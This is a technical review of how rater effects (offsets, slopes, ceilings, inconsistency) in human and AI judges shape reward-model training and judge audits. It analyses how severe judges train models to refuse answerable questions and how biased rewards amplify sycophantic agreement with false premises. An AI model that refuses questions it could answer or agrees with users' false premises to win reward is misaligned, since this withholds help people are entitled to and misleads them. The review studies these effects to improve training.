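A constant offset in a judge's scores cancels out only if it shifts everything that training compares by the same amount, so it doesn't cancel when developers compare those scores with a fixed value, such as a set reward for declining to answer.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, give a model a score of 1 for an answer the judge accepts, 0 for one it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know". With an accurate judge, answering has the higher expected score when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a lenient judge also accepts 30% of wrong answers, a model with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q + 0.3(1-q)$ from answering, which exceeds 0.5 once $q$ is above 29%. A severe judge that rejects all wrong answers and 40% of right ones raises this threshold to 83%. Leniency therefore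 encourages guessing and severity encourages refusal, and in Yue and Vance's training runs, severe judges did teach models to refuse questions they could answer.

Changing the reward for abstaining may not compensate. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group that contains only rejected answers and abstentions, it computes the same advantages whether an abstention earns 0.5 or 0.85. Yue and Vance had to remove that division to test a higher reward.

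A fixed score cut has a similar effect. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model only on answers that score at least 4. The accurate judge lets through one correction. The judge that adds a point to every answer lets through both corrections and one agreeing answer, so a third of the training data endorses the false premise. If the judge adds two points, all four answers pass and the share returns to half, as in the model's original answers. Adding the same number of points to every answer cannot raise the share above half in this example, because at least as many corrections as agreeing answers pass at every cut. The judge that favours agreement raises it to two thirds, since two of the three answers it lets through agree with the user.

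Keeping a fixed proportion of answers, such as the best quarter, avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score does not change the answers' order. Yue and Vance set some of their judges' thresholds this way, raising them until each judge accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. This equalises the judges' overall strictness, but a judge may still be much stricter on one kind of question than on another.

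Pass-or-fail judges apply a cut to every answer, so their leniency does not act as a constant. With a pass mark of 4, one of the four answers passes under the accurate judge, three pass if the judge adds a point, and all four pass if it adds two. Bay and Yearick show that when $k$ of $G$ answers pass, GRPO's update moves the model from the failed answers towards the passed ones with a strength of

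$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The strength is 0.43 when one or three of the four answers pass and zero when all of them do. If verdicts are independent, a judge that passes 70% of answers would give all eight answers in a group the same verdict about 6% of the time. At a pass rate of 95%, this would happen in two thirds of groups, and the model would learn nothing from them. A very severe judge would have the same effect by failing every answer in many groups.

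On longer scales, a whole group of answers can tie at the top score. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, between 27% and 32% of groups had no spread in scores in the first 800 training steps, and 44% had none at step 1,000. A lenient judge reaches the top score sooner, but such figures don't prove leniency, because the answers may all be good or nearly identical. A finer scale reduces ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer tied pairs than true-or-false verdicts in all eight comparisons. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared the answers in pairs whenever all eight in a group tied. This raised the medical model's score on HealthBench's hard questions from 36.4 to 39.0, with one training run of each kind.

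A ceiling on scores can also make general leniency favor agreement. Suppose an excellent correction deserves 5, a clumsy one deserves 2, and both agreeing answers deserve 3. The corrections have the higher average, and training with $\beta = 1$ would reduce agreement from 50% to 20%. If the judge adds two points to every score but cannot go above 5, the corrections get 5 and 4 and the agreeing answers both get 5. Agreement then rises to 59%, even though the judge has no preference for it, because the ceiling keeps the best correction from scoring above the agreeing answers.

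An offset also matters when different judges score answers in the same group. If a judge that is two points more lenient than the others happens to score only the better agreeing answer, that answer gets 5, the highest score in the group. The corrections still score 4 and 3, but their advantages fall from 1.41 to 0.45 and from 0 to −0.45, because the new score changes the group's mean and standard deviation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, observed errors spreading in this way when the same grader scored fixed groups of answers twice. The two sets of scores could even push the model in opposite directions.

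If developers randomly assign judges of differing leniency to the answers in a group, no kind of answer benefits on average, but the updates become noisier. Systematic assignment is worse. If long answers go to a more lenient judge, for example, training rewards length. Having one judge score every answer in a group removes both problems, even if different groups have different judges.

A less obvious exception arises when the model learns from answers written by an earlier version of itself or by another source. The effects of a constant reward then no longer cancel out, and a positive constant pushes the model to imitate the stored answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that adding a constant to the reward is harmless on average only when the answers come from the current policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that shifting the baseline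 by a constant can keep the policy close to answers that the stored data cover well. A judge's overall leniency could therefore affect how far the model moves from old data. Subtracting the judge's mean score for each prompt would remove this effect.

### Changes of scale

Judges can also differ in slope, meaning how far apart they score good and bad answers. One judge might score the four answers 4, 3, 3 and 2, while another that stays closer to the middle of the scale scores them 3.2, 3, 3 and 2.8. The order is the same, but the gaps are a fifth as large.

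Slope has no effect on which answer scores highest, so choosing the best of several answers gives the same result. It does affect the predicted strength of a preference. In the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling the slope turns a one-point lead into a two-point lead, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a separate slope and offset for each of 1,394 human raters. Compared with using a single slope and offset for everyone, this reduced the Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7% but left the accuracy of pairwise predictions unchanged at 68.34%.

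With a KL penalty, doubling the slope has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Training with the accurate judge reduces agreement to 27%. It would reduce agreement to 12% if the judge's scores were twice as far apart, and to 38% if they were half as far apart. A judge with central tendency, whose scores are closer together, therefore changes the model in the same direction but by less.

GRPO removes slope when it divides by the standard deviation, so both judges give the same advantages. This is a problem if the scores are noisy. An error of 0.2 on one answer is small for the judge whose group has a standard deviation of 0.71. For the compressed judge, whose group has a standard deviation of 0.14, it is large enough to raise the better of the agreeing answers to the same score as the better of the corrections. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025)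 found that leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity when the rewards came from a noisy reward model. Without the division, however, prompts with widely spread scores have more influence on training.

Slope still matters if developers add several rewards together before the division. Suppose a correction gets 4 for accuracy and 1 for tone, while an agreeing answer gets 2 and 2.5. The correction wins 5 to 4.5. If the tone judge doubled its scores, the agreeing answer would win 7 to 6, although neither judge's ranking had changed. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that such reversals can happen in GRPO and avoids them by normalising each reward separately before adding them. An offset on either reward would still cancel.

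GRPO's normalisation removes only shifts and rescalings of the rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about a deliberate non-linear change to the rewards, but it also applies to rater effects. A ceiling is non-linear, and so is ordinary severity in the Rasch model, which is constant in logits but not in marks. In the earlier worked example, the severe rater separated works of quality 2 and 3 by 0.31 marks and the lenient rater by only 0.13. A judge with constant severity can therefore still change what a model learns, mainly by making good answers harder to tell apart.

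### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove how much reward maximisation with a KL penalty changes a behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a false premise and 0 if it does not. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in the average of $g$ for one prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

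The covariance is positive if answers that agree tend to have a higher value of $e^{\beta r}$ than answers that don't. Researchers can calculate it from answers written by the starting model, before any training. With the accurate judge's scores for the four answers, the covariance is −5.9 and $Z$ is 25.5, so agreement falls by 23 percentage points, from 50% to 27%. With the judge that favours agreement, the covariance is 16.0 and $Z$ is 69.4, so agreement rises by 23 points. The theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, so $g$ could also measure praise or length.

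The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false premise. In the original example, the judge that favours agreement raises this rate from 50% to 73%. If the rate started at 1%, the same judge would raise it only to 2.7%, so its bias can do much more damage when the model is already unsure.

Theorem 2 concerns weak training, where $\beta$ is small. There $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, so whether agreement rises depends on the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. For a single prompt, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. For a set of prompts, it rises overall if the covariance is positive on average.

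These two theorems take the reward as given, so they apply to an AI judge's scores as well as to a reward model trained on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from rules or models could avoid the biases of human annotators. Under their theorems, this would help only if the rules or models did not also reward agreement more than correction.

Theorem 4 traces the reward gap back to the annotators' choices. It uses what Shapira and colleagues call the mixed-pair bias statistic, where a mixed pair is one agreeing answer and one correction:

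$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correction preferred})}$$

The average is taken over mixed pairs, each with one agreeing answer and one correction, drawn from the starting model's answers. If a Bradley–Terry reward model can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly, and has enough data to do so, $B$ equals the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. The reward model therefore favours agreement if and only if $B$ is positive. For the four answers, $B$ is −1 with the accurate judge's scores and +1 with the scores of the judge that favours agreement.

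$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of their comparisons with corrections. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.1, because a 1% win rate is so far below even in log-odds that it outweighs the 60% rate on the other answers. The learned reward therefore slightly favours correction. An audit that reports only the percentage of agreeing answers preferred can get the direction of the bias wrong.

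These results may not fully apply to real training. The theorems describe a policy optimised perfectly and separately for each prompt, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one can change its responses to others. Theorem 4 also assumes a perfectly trained reward model. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity and exploitation of the reward model's errors could alter the predicted effects.

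Comparing average rewards can also fail under stronger training, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer gets 1, while 90% of corrections get 0 and the other 10% get 5. Agreement has the higher average, and training increases it at $\beta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 1$, agreement falls because the few corrections that score 5 get so much weight. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores could make a model sycophantic even though corrections earn more on average.

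Real preferences may not fit Bradley–Terry scores either, for example if annotators prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the learned reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that $B$ still predicts the direction correctly if it is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and no preference is too close to certain.

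The theorems make it possible to compare the two kinds of leniency directly. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality $q$, plus a constant $c$ for every answer, plus a bonus $\delta$ if the answer agrees with the user. Substituting this into the formula for the trained policy gives

$$\text{odds of agreement after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}} \times e^{\beta\delta}$$

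where $M$ is the average of $e^{\beta q}$ for each kind of answer. The constant $c$ has dropped out. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the two averages is 0.37, so a bonus of less than one point only weakens the training against agreement, and a bonus of more than one point reverses it.

General leniency and leniency towards agreement, $\delta$, are therefore different causes of sycophancy. General leniency can affect sycophancy only through something like a ceiling or a fixed cut, and developers can often remove that effect by changing the scale or the training method. Those changes would not remove $\delta$. Researchers also cannot estimate $\delta$ from a judge's average severity; they have to compare the judge's errors on agreeing and correcting answers to the same prompts.

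## Rater effects among the humans who set the standard

Anchoring places an AI judge on the human scale, so any fault in the human marks becomes part of the standard. The choice of human raters matters too. SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written news summaries, has marks from three experts and five crowd workers for 1,600 summaries. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the human marks and another to the marks of AI judges. The estimates of summary quality from the seven largest judges' marks had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from the whole human panel, but 0.69 with those from the experts alone.

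Both comparisons used the same judges and summaries, and the statistical models adjusted for each rater's overall severity. The crowd workers must therefore have ranked the summaries differently from the experts or scored them less consistently. The experts could still be wrong, since they and the AI judges may share the same tastes.

Human raters can also cluster their marks at the top of a scale. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the human marks for factual consistency in SummEval, and 88% of those for fluency, were 5 out of 5. Google's Gemini-Pro gave a 5 for consistency only 18% of the time and almost never gave one for fluency. Gemini-Pro looks severe compared with the human raters, but the marks alone can't show whether the model is too strict or the people are too generous. Adding four examples to the prompt for Gemini-Flash, a related model,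 raised its share of top marks for fluency from 1% to 68%. This brought its marks closer to the human raters', though those may have been too generous.

The hate-speech scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used as their anchor had its own problems, even though 11,143 people had contributed ratings. Its ten questions originally offered three or five answers each. To make the scale work for human raters, its developers merged answers on eight questions and reduced five of those, including the ones on violence and genocide, to two options. Sachdeva and Boudol also cite earlier work in which people rated comments differently when the comments targeted a group they belonged to, which means the human standard itself contains differential severity.

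### Refitting OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies a rater model to marks from an early OpenAI experiment in feedback training, published in 2020. Fifteen trained raters had marked summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered summaries from 19 systems, counting human writers and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences.

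Only 371 summaries had marks from at least two raters. Weighted kappa on these ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, although raters gave identical accuracy marks 68.5% of the time. Most raters gave many 7s and few low marks, which reduces kappa even when raw agreement is high.

Raters 02, 06 and 08 were consistently lenient, and Raters 04, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Most of the others were near the average. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds for many systems, a sign of central tendency. These estimates are uncertain because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish made them separately for each system. The model had to estimate a severity and six thresholds for each combination of rater and system, from only about 22 ratings if the data were spread evenly.

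Adjusting for rater effects changed the ranking of the systems. By average mark, the best of the trained models was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human-written news summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of data came second, and a model of that size trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment, that feedback-trained model and another with 1.3 billion parameters took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Models trained only to predict text remained near the bottom.

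Some of this change was not due to rater effects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a statistical model that converts marks to logits but has no rater terms, and the larger feedback-trained model had already risen to second place in those results.

They conclude that some systems looked strong only because lenient raters had marked them. But most raters marked all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a generally lenient rater should have raised every system's average by a similar amount. The ranking could still have changed if raters were stricter toward some systems than others, or if central tendency held down the marks of the best systems.

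The estimation method may also have contributed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their study a proof of concept, tried to fit a single model to all the systems, but the data could not identify its parameters, so they fitted one model per system. Separately fitted models have no common zero point unless an analyst anchors them, and the paper describes no anchoring. Some of the apparent differences between systems may therefore be differences between scales.

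Re-analysing existing labels can reveal differences between raters and show that a published ranking depends on how an analyst handles those differences. Finding out which ranking is right would take outside evidence, such as new marks from experts on the same summaries. The re-analysis also can't show how severity affected the models' training, because OpenAI used these marks only for evaluation. It trained its reward model on pairwise choices, where a rater's overall severity cancels out.

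### Raters who disagree with themselves

A severity estimate is useful only if the rater is reasonably steady. PRISM, a public dataset, allows a check on this because some of its 1,500 participants scored the same chatbot answer more than once. One participant scored a chatbot's offer to help, made in reply to "Hello", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). For the median rater, the share was 56%, so raters with many such pairs must have been more consistent than the rest.

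In 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the exchanges were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. This average doesn't measure how common such differences are, because it leaves out identical exchanges with similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the cases to raters having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These are interpretations, and others are possible. PRISM participants compared answers from several chatbots, so the score for a plain greeting might have depended on the answers shown with it.

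Inconsistent raters can also make the standard more lenient. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. A developer who filters raters for consistency may therefore unintentionally make the standard stricter. Part of the difference in ratings could arise because a person who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

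Raters may also change gradually as they work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, with a clear trend for two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs had become more common. This fits the idea that annotators start to repeat labels when they are tired, but the sample is very small, and labelling sentiment differs from comparing chatbot answers.

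In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a more specific kind of drift, in which raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that validate the user immediately and unconditionally. This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no new data. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who repeatedly view violent and abusive material. There is little public evidence of such strain among people who compare chatbot answers.

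The paper uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how such a bias could reach a trained model. Suppose strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two equally good answers. The overall preference for the comforting answer rises from 50% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly scores that answer 0.12 higher. Training on this reward with a KL penalty of strength 1 raises the odds of the comforting answer by 13%. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the odds more than triple.

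Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the bias if the new raters worked under the same conditions. Shared conditions would also make the panel less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who provide preference labels.

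Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that looks for traces of the bias in models' answers. It would use 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. For each answer, researchers would measure features such as how early it validates the user and how much of it is validation rather than practical help. If the hypothesis is right, unconditional validation should appear mostly in answers to distressed users, whereas general training for warmth might affect all four groups.

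The planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. It could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether strain affected human raters, particularly since OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of the stages. A direct test would need records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, and those records are usually proprietary.

### Correcting each rater inside the reward model

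A rater model like the one Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used tries to remove raters' habits from the estimate of quality. Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), instead predicts the score a particular rater would give, habits included. It starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and leaves that model unchanged. For each rater $j$, it then fits a line from the reward model's score $r_i$ for answer $i$ to the rater's own score $s_{ji}$:

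$$s_{ji} = a_j r_i + b_j + \text{error}$$

The offset $b_j$ is higher for a lenient rater, and the slope $a_j$ is higher for one who spreads scores further apart. With only a few scores per rater, both estimates are noisy. PEBS therefore pulls each one toward the average for all raters. For the offset,

$$\hat b_j = \omega_j b_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar b, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

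Here $\bar b$ is the average offset, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the raters' true offsets, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of rater $j$'s estimate, which shrinks as the rater scores more answers. PEBS estimates $\tau^2$ by taking the variance of the fitted offsets and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. It treats slopes the same way.

On PRISM, Raj estimated $\tau^2$ for the offsets at 115.7 and the standard deviation of the error at 23.5 points. Suppose a rater's offset appears to be 20 points above average. If the estimate comes from six scores, $V_j$ is about $23.5^2/6$, or 92, so $\omega_j$ is 0.56 and PEBS keeps 11 of the 20 points. With 60 scores, it keeps 18.5.

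Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM users by predicting scores left out of the fitting. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error in points.

| Calibration | Error | Change from shared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One shared line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The improvement fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when whole conversations were missing from the fitting data. PEBS needed at least five scores per rater to beat the shared line, and its predictions were worse for 28.1% of users. The remaining error of about 23 points is large. Some of it may come from the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in the same dataset, which a fixed slope and offset cannot remove.

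Most of the gain comes from correcting for severity. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slopes. Correcting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information, because a rater's average helps predict that rater's next score regardless of the answer. Demographic groups could not replace these individual corrections. Of six characteristics tested, only gender had a clear relationship with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

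PEBS cannot change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as the rater's slope is positive. With a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 30, reward-model scores of 40 and 60 become 50 and 60, so the second answer still scores higher. Raj states this as a proposition, and it explains why the individual corrections left pair accuracy unchanged. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, without affecting the result.

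The same proposition limits what PEBS can do about sycophancy. If the reward model scores a flattering answer above an honest correction, PEBS preserves that order for every rater with a positive slope. It has no term for extra leniency toward flattering answers, so it leaves the bonus $\delta$ in place.

PEBS can still affect training methods that use the size of the gap between scores. It lowered the average Bradley–Terry loss, but the loss for the median pair hardly changed, and a minority of raters accounted for the gain. The slopes must have produced this gain, because offsets cancel in pairwise comparisons, although Raj links it to raters with unusual offsets.

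Raj also tested the corrected reward in a small reinforcement learning experiment, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With the uncorrected reward, performance collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached 1.0. With the PEBS-corrected reward, performance held up, and judge reward was 2.16 higher. Raj's one-sentence description of the experiment doesn't give the number of training runs or a comparison with a reward rescaled in the same way for every rater. That comparison matters because a smaller slope weakens the push toward high rewards, so uniform rescaling alone might have stabilised training.

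In another experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on those pairs. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model in one run, and by 12.9 points for a Mistral model across seven runs. PEBS may not have caused these gains, because if the new labels recorded only which answer scored higher, the uncorrected reward model would have produced nearly identical labels.

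PEBS failed badly with some other base models in tests on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores answers on five qualities but does not identify its raters. Raj therefore treated the five qualities as if they were five raters. When the reward model had learned to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3, but made it 2.7 times as large with Llama-3-8B and 2.1 times as large with Yi-1.5-34B. In both failures, the reward model's predictions were close together, which may have left PEBS too little variation to fit a reliable line. Because these tests did not compare individual human raters, they are better evidence of the method's dependence on a working reward model than of differences between people. On the human ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried.

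## Audits of AI judges on rating scales

Researchers find an AI judge's rater effects by having it mark work that people have also marked, then analysing the differences. Sunkavalli's audit, the most detailed of this kind, had 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Graders mark ENEM essays on five criteria, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a 2012 essay-scoring competition, and cover four writing tasks with different scales.

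Each judge scored every essay at least three times, so its lasting habits can be separated from random variation. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, although the only proof of that date is Sunkavalli's own records. Fixing them in advance is valuable because 12 judges form 66 pairs, and a few pairs will differ strikingly by chance. The judges had to answer within 100 tokens (short pieces of text), so they gave scores without reasoning first. A judge that reasons before scoring might behave differently.

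Three other studies fit Rasch models to ratings from both people and language models. Sachdeva and Boudol had language models rate hate speech, and Cong and colleagues had small open ones score the SummEval news summaries. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) compared ten language models with two certified examiners on texts by 30 American college students learning Chinese.

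| Work rated | Human raters | AI judges | Zero point for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 977 Portuguese essays | One pooled score per essay | 12 | The human scores |
| 1,400 English essays | Two trained raters per essay | 11 | The two raters' average |
| 70 hate-speech comments, 5,990 in some tests | Over 200 per comment in the small set, at least 4 in the large one | 9, or 33 in one test | The human scale |
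| 1,600 news summaries | Three experts and five crowd workers | 17 | Each panel's own average |
| 120 texts in Chinese | Two examiners | 10 | The average of all 12 raters |

Each study can measure leniency only relative to its zero point. Cong and colleagues' results can't show whether people or models were stricter, because each panel has its own zero. For the Portuguese essays, the zero point is based on human scores from essay-correction websites, which published one score per essay without identifying the grader. If those graders were generous, every judge will look too severe. The 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient judges doesn't depend on the zero point.

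### How severe the judges are

Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays below the human reference, and all 11 judges that marked the English essays were harsher than the trained raters on every task.

| Judge | Portuguese essays: points above or below human scores | Correlation with human scores | English essays: average distance from human marks, as % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
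| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

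A developer who chose the judge with the highest correlation would choose Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the essays 147 points too low. The correlations look low, but unreliable human scores probably reduce them. On the English tasks, the best judges correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained rater correlated with the first at 0.62 to 0.77. On one task, the best judge's correlation was higher than the second rater's. *Comparing English Essay Scoring* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a similar correlation of 0.58 for ChatGPT-4o on 1,244 essays by non-native speakers.

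The two human raters differed in severity by no more than 1% of the scale on any English task, while the harshest and mildest of the 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. That comparison is a little unfair, since the extremes of a group of 11 will normally lie further apart than two people do. Using standard deviations, Sunkavalli still found 8 to 15 times as much variation among the judges as between the human raters. The human raters had also trained for the work, while the judges had only a written scoring guide.

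Jiao and colleagues found smaller differences. One of their examiners gave each model scored examples and guidance before scoring. When the raters gave each text a single overall mark, eight of the ten models were within 0.4 logits of the panel's average, and the two examiners were 0.6 logits apart. The other two models were OpenAI's o1, 0.50 logits from the average, and Google's Gemini 2.0, the harshest rater at 1.25. The models were still stricter than people, by about 0.6 logits on average. The scored examples may have brought the models closer together, but the two studies also used different models, languages and scales. In the published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), the researchers warn that their sample is too small to rank the models.

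*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), by the same three researchers, applied generalizability theory to writing tasks of this kind. Human raters varied more in severity than AI raters did, the opposite of Sunkavalli's result. But with two tasks of each type and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The AI raters disagreed more about which students were better, so they were not interchangeable despite their similar severity.

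In Sachdeva and Boudol's statistical model of hate speech ratings, a severe rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful. All nine AI models were more lenient than the median person, meaning they were more willing to call a comment hateful. Their severity ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. At −1.27, a rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are about 3.6 times those of a rater at zero.

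The models found more fault than people did in both essays and social media comments, which suggests that AI judges aren't generally lenient. But people wrote all of this material. In feedback training, AI judges mark answers written by language models, and these audits can't show whether they are as critical of those answers.

Sachdeva and Boudol also compared severity with capability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, across 33 models. More capable models were closer to the median person, with a correlation of 0.52. Capability therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity, and the cause may be something that changed alongside it, such as how developers train newer models. Many of the models come from the same companies, so they are not 33 independent cases. Sunkavalli's results show no similar trend. On the Portuguese essays, the two judges closest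 to the human scores were cheap models, and both versions of Anthropic's premium Opus model were more than 100 points too harsh.

To test whether severity affects the choice of judge, Sunkavalli also ranked the judges by weighted kappa, then subtracted each judge's average severity and ranked them again on essays not used to estimate the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that random corrections could produce. The test could have missed reversals smaller than about 0.11, so it rules out only large effects on the ranking.

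### Severity that depends on the work

A judge's average severity on one task is a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays but the fifth harshest of 11 on the English ones. The two sets differed in language, topic and scale. To isolate one of these differences, Sunkavalli had the judges give some of the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate marks. This change alone shifted the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

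Severity can also vary between criteria within one task. A third work titled *Judging the Judges*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, compared a language model with a human expert on English essays. The model matched the expert's overall severity but was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. Several models in Jiao and colleagues' study showed the same pattern. DeepSeek V3's severity was −0.30 for completing the task and +0.54 for language use, and ChatGPT-4o's was −0.20 and +0.40. ChatGPT 3.5 was instead more lenient on language use (−0.55) than on completing the task (−0.13).

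This pattern may be harmless if a developer uses only total scores, but in training it changes which qualities the policy must improve to pass each criterion. If a judge seldom passes answers on language but often does on ideas, polishing the language may earn more reward than improving weak ideas.

The hate-speech models' severity varied by question too. They were more willing than their overall severity predicted to call a comment hate speech, but generally less willing to say that it dehumanised people, called for violence or called for genocide. One comment used profanity and told an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people said it was dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Another comment described violence against disabled people, and 75% of people but only 11% of models judged it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the questions about extreme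 content literally, but apply the hate speech label to almost any negative remark near the name of a vulnerable group. They suspect safety training is the cause, but did not test this.

Severity also depended on whom a comment targeted. Of 126 interactions between model and target group, 82 were significant, far more than chance would produce. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. The more capable models generally rated comments about Black people as less hateful than predicted, while the less capable ones generally rated them as more hateful.

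These interactions measure differences from the human raters, not from an unbiased standard. If the human raters underrated hatefulness toward a group, an accurate model would appear too quick to flag comments about that group.

### Severity and the quality of essays

On the Portuguese essays, the judges seemed lenient to weak writers and very harsh to strong ones. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the fifth of essays that people scored lowest, and 216 points below for the fifth that people scored highest.

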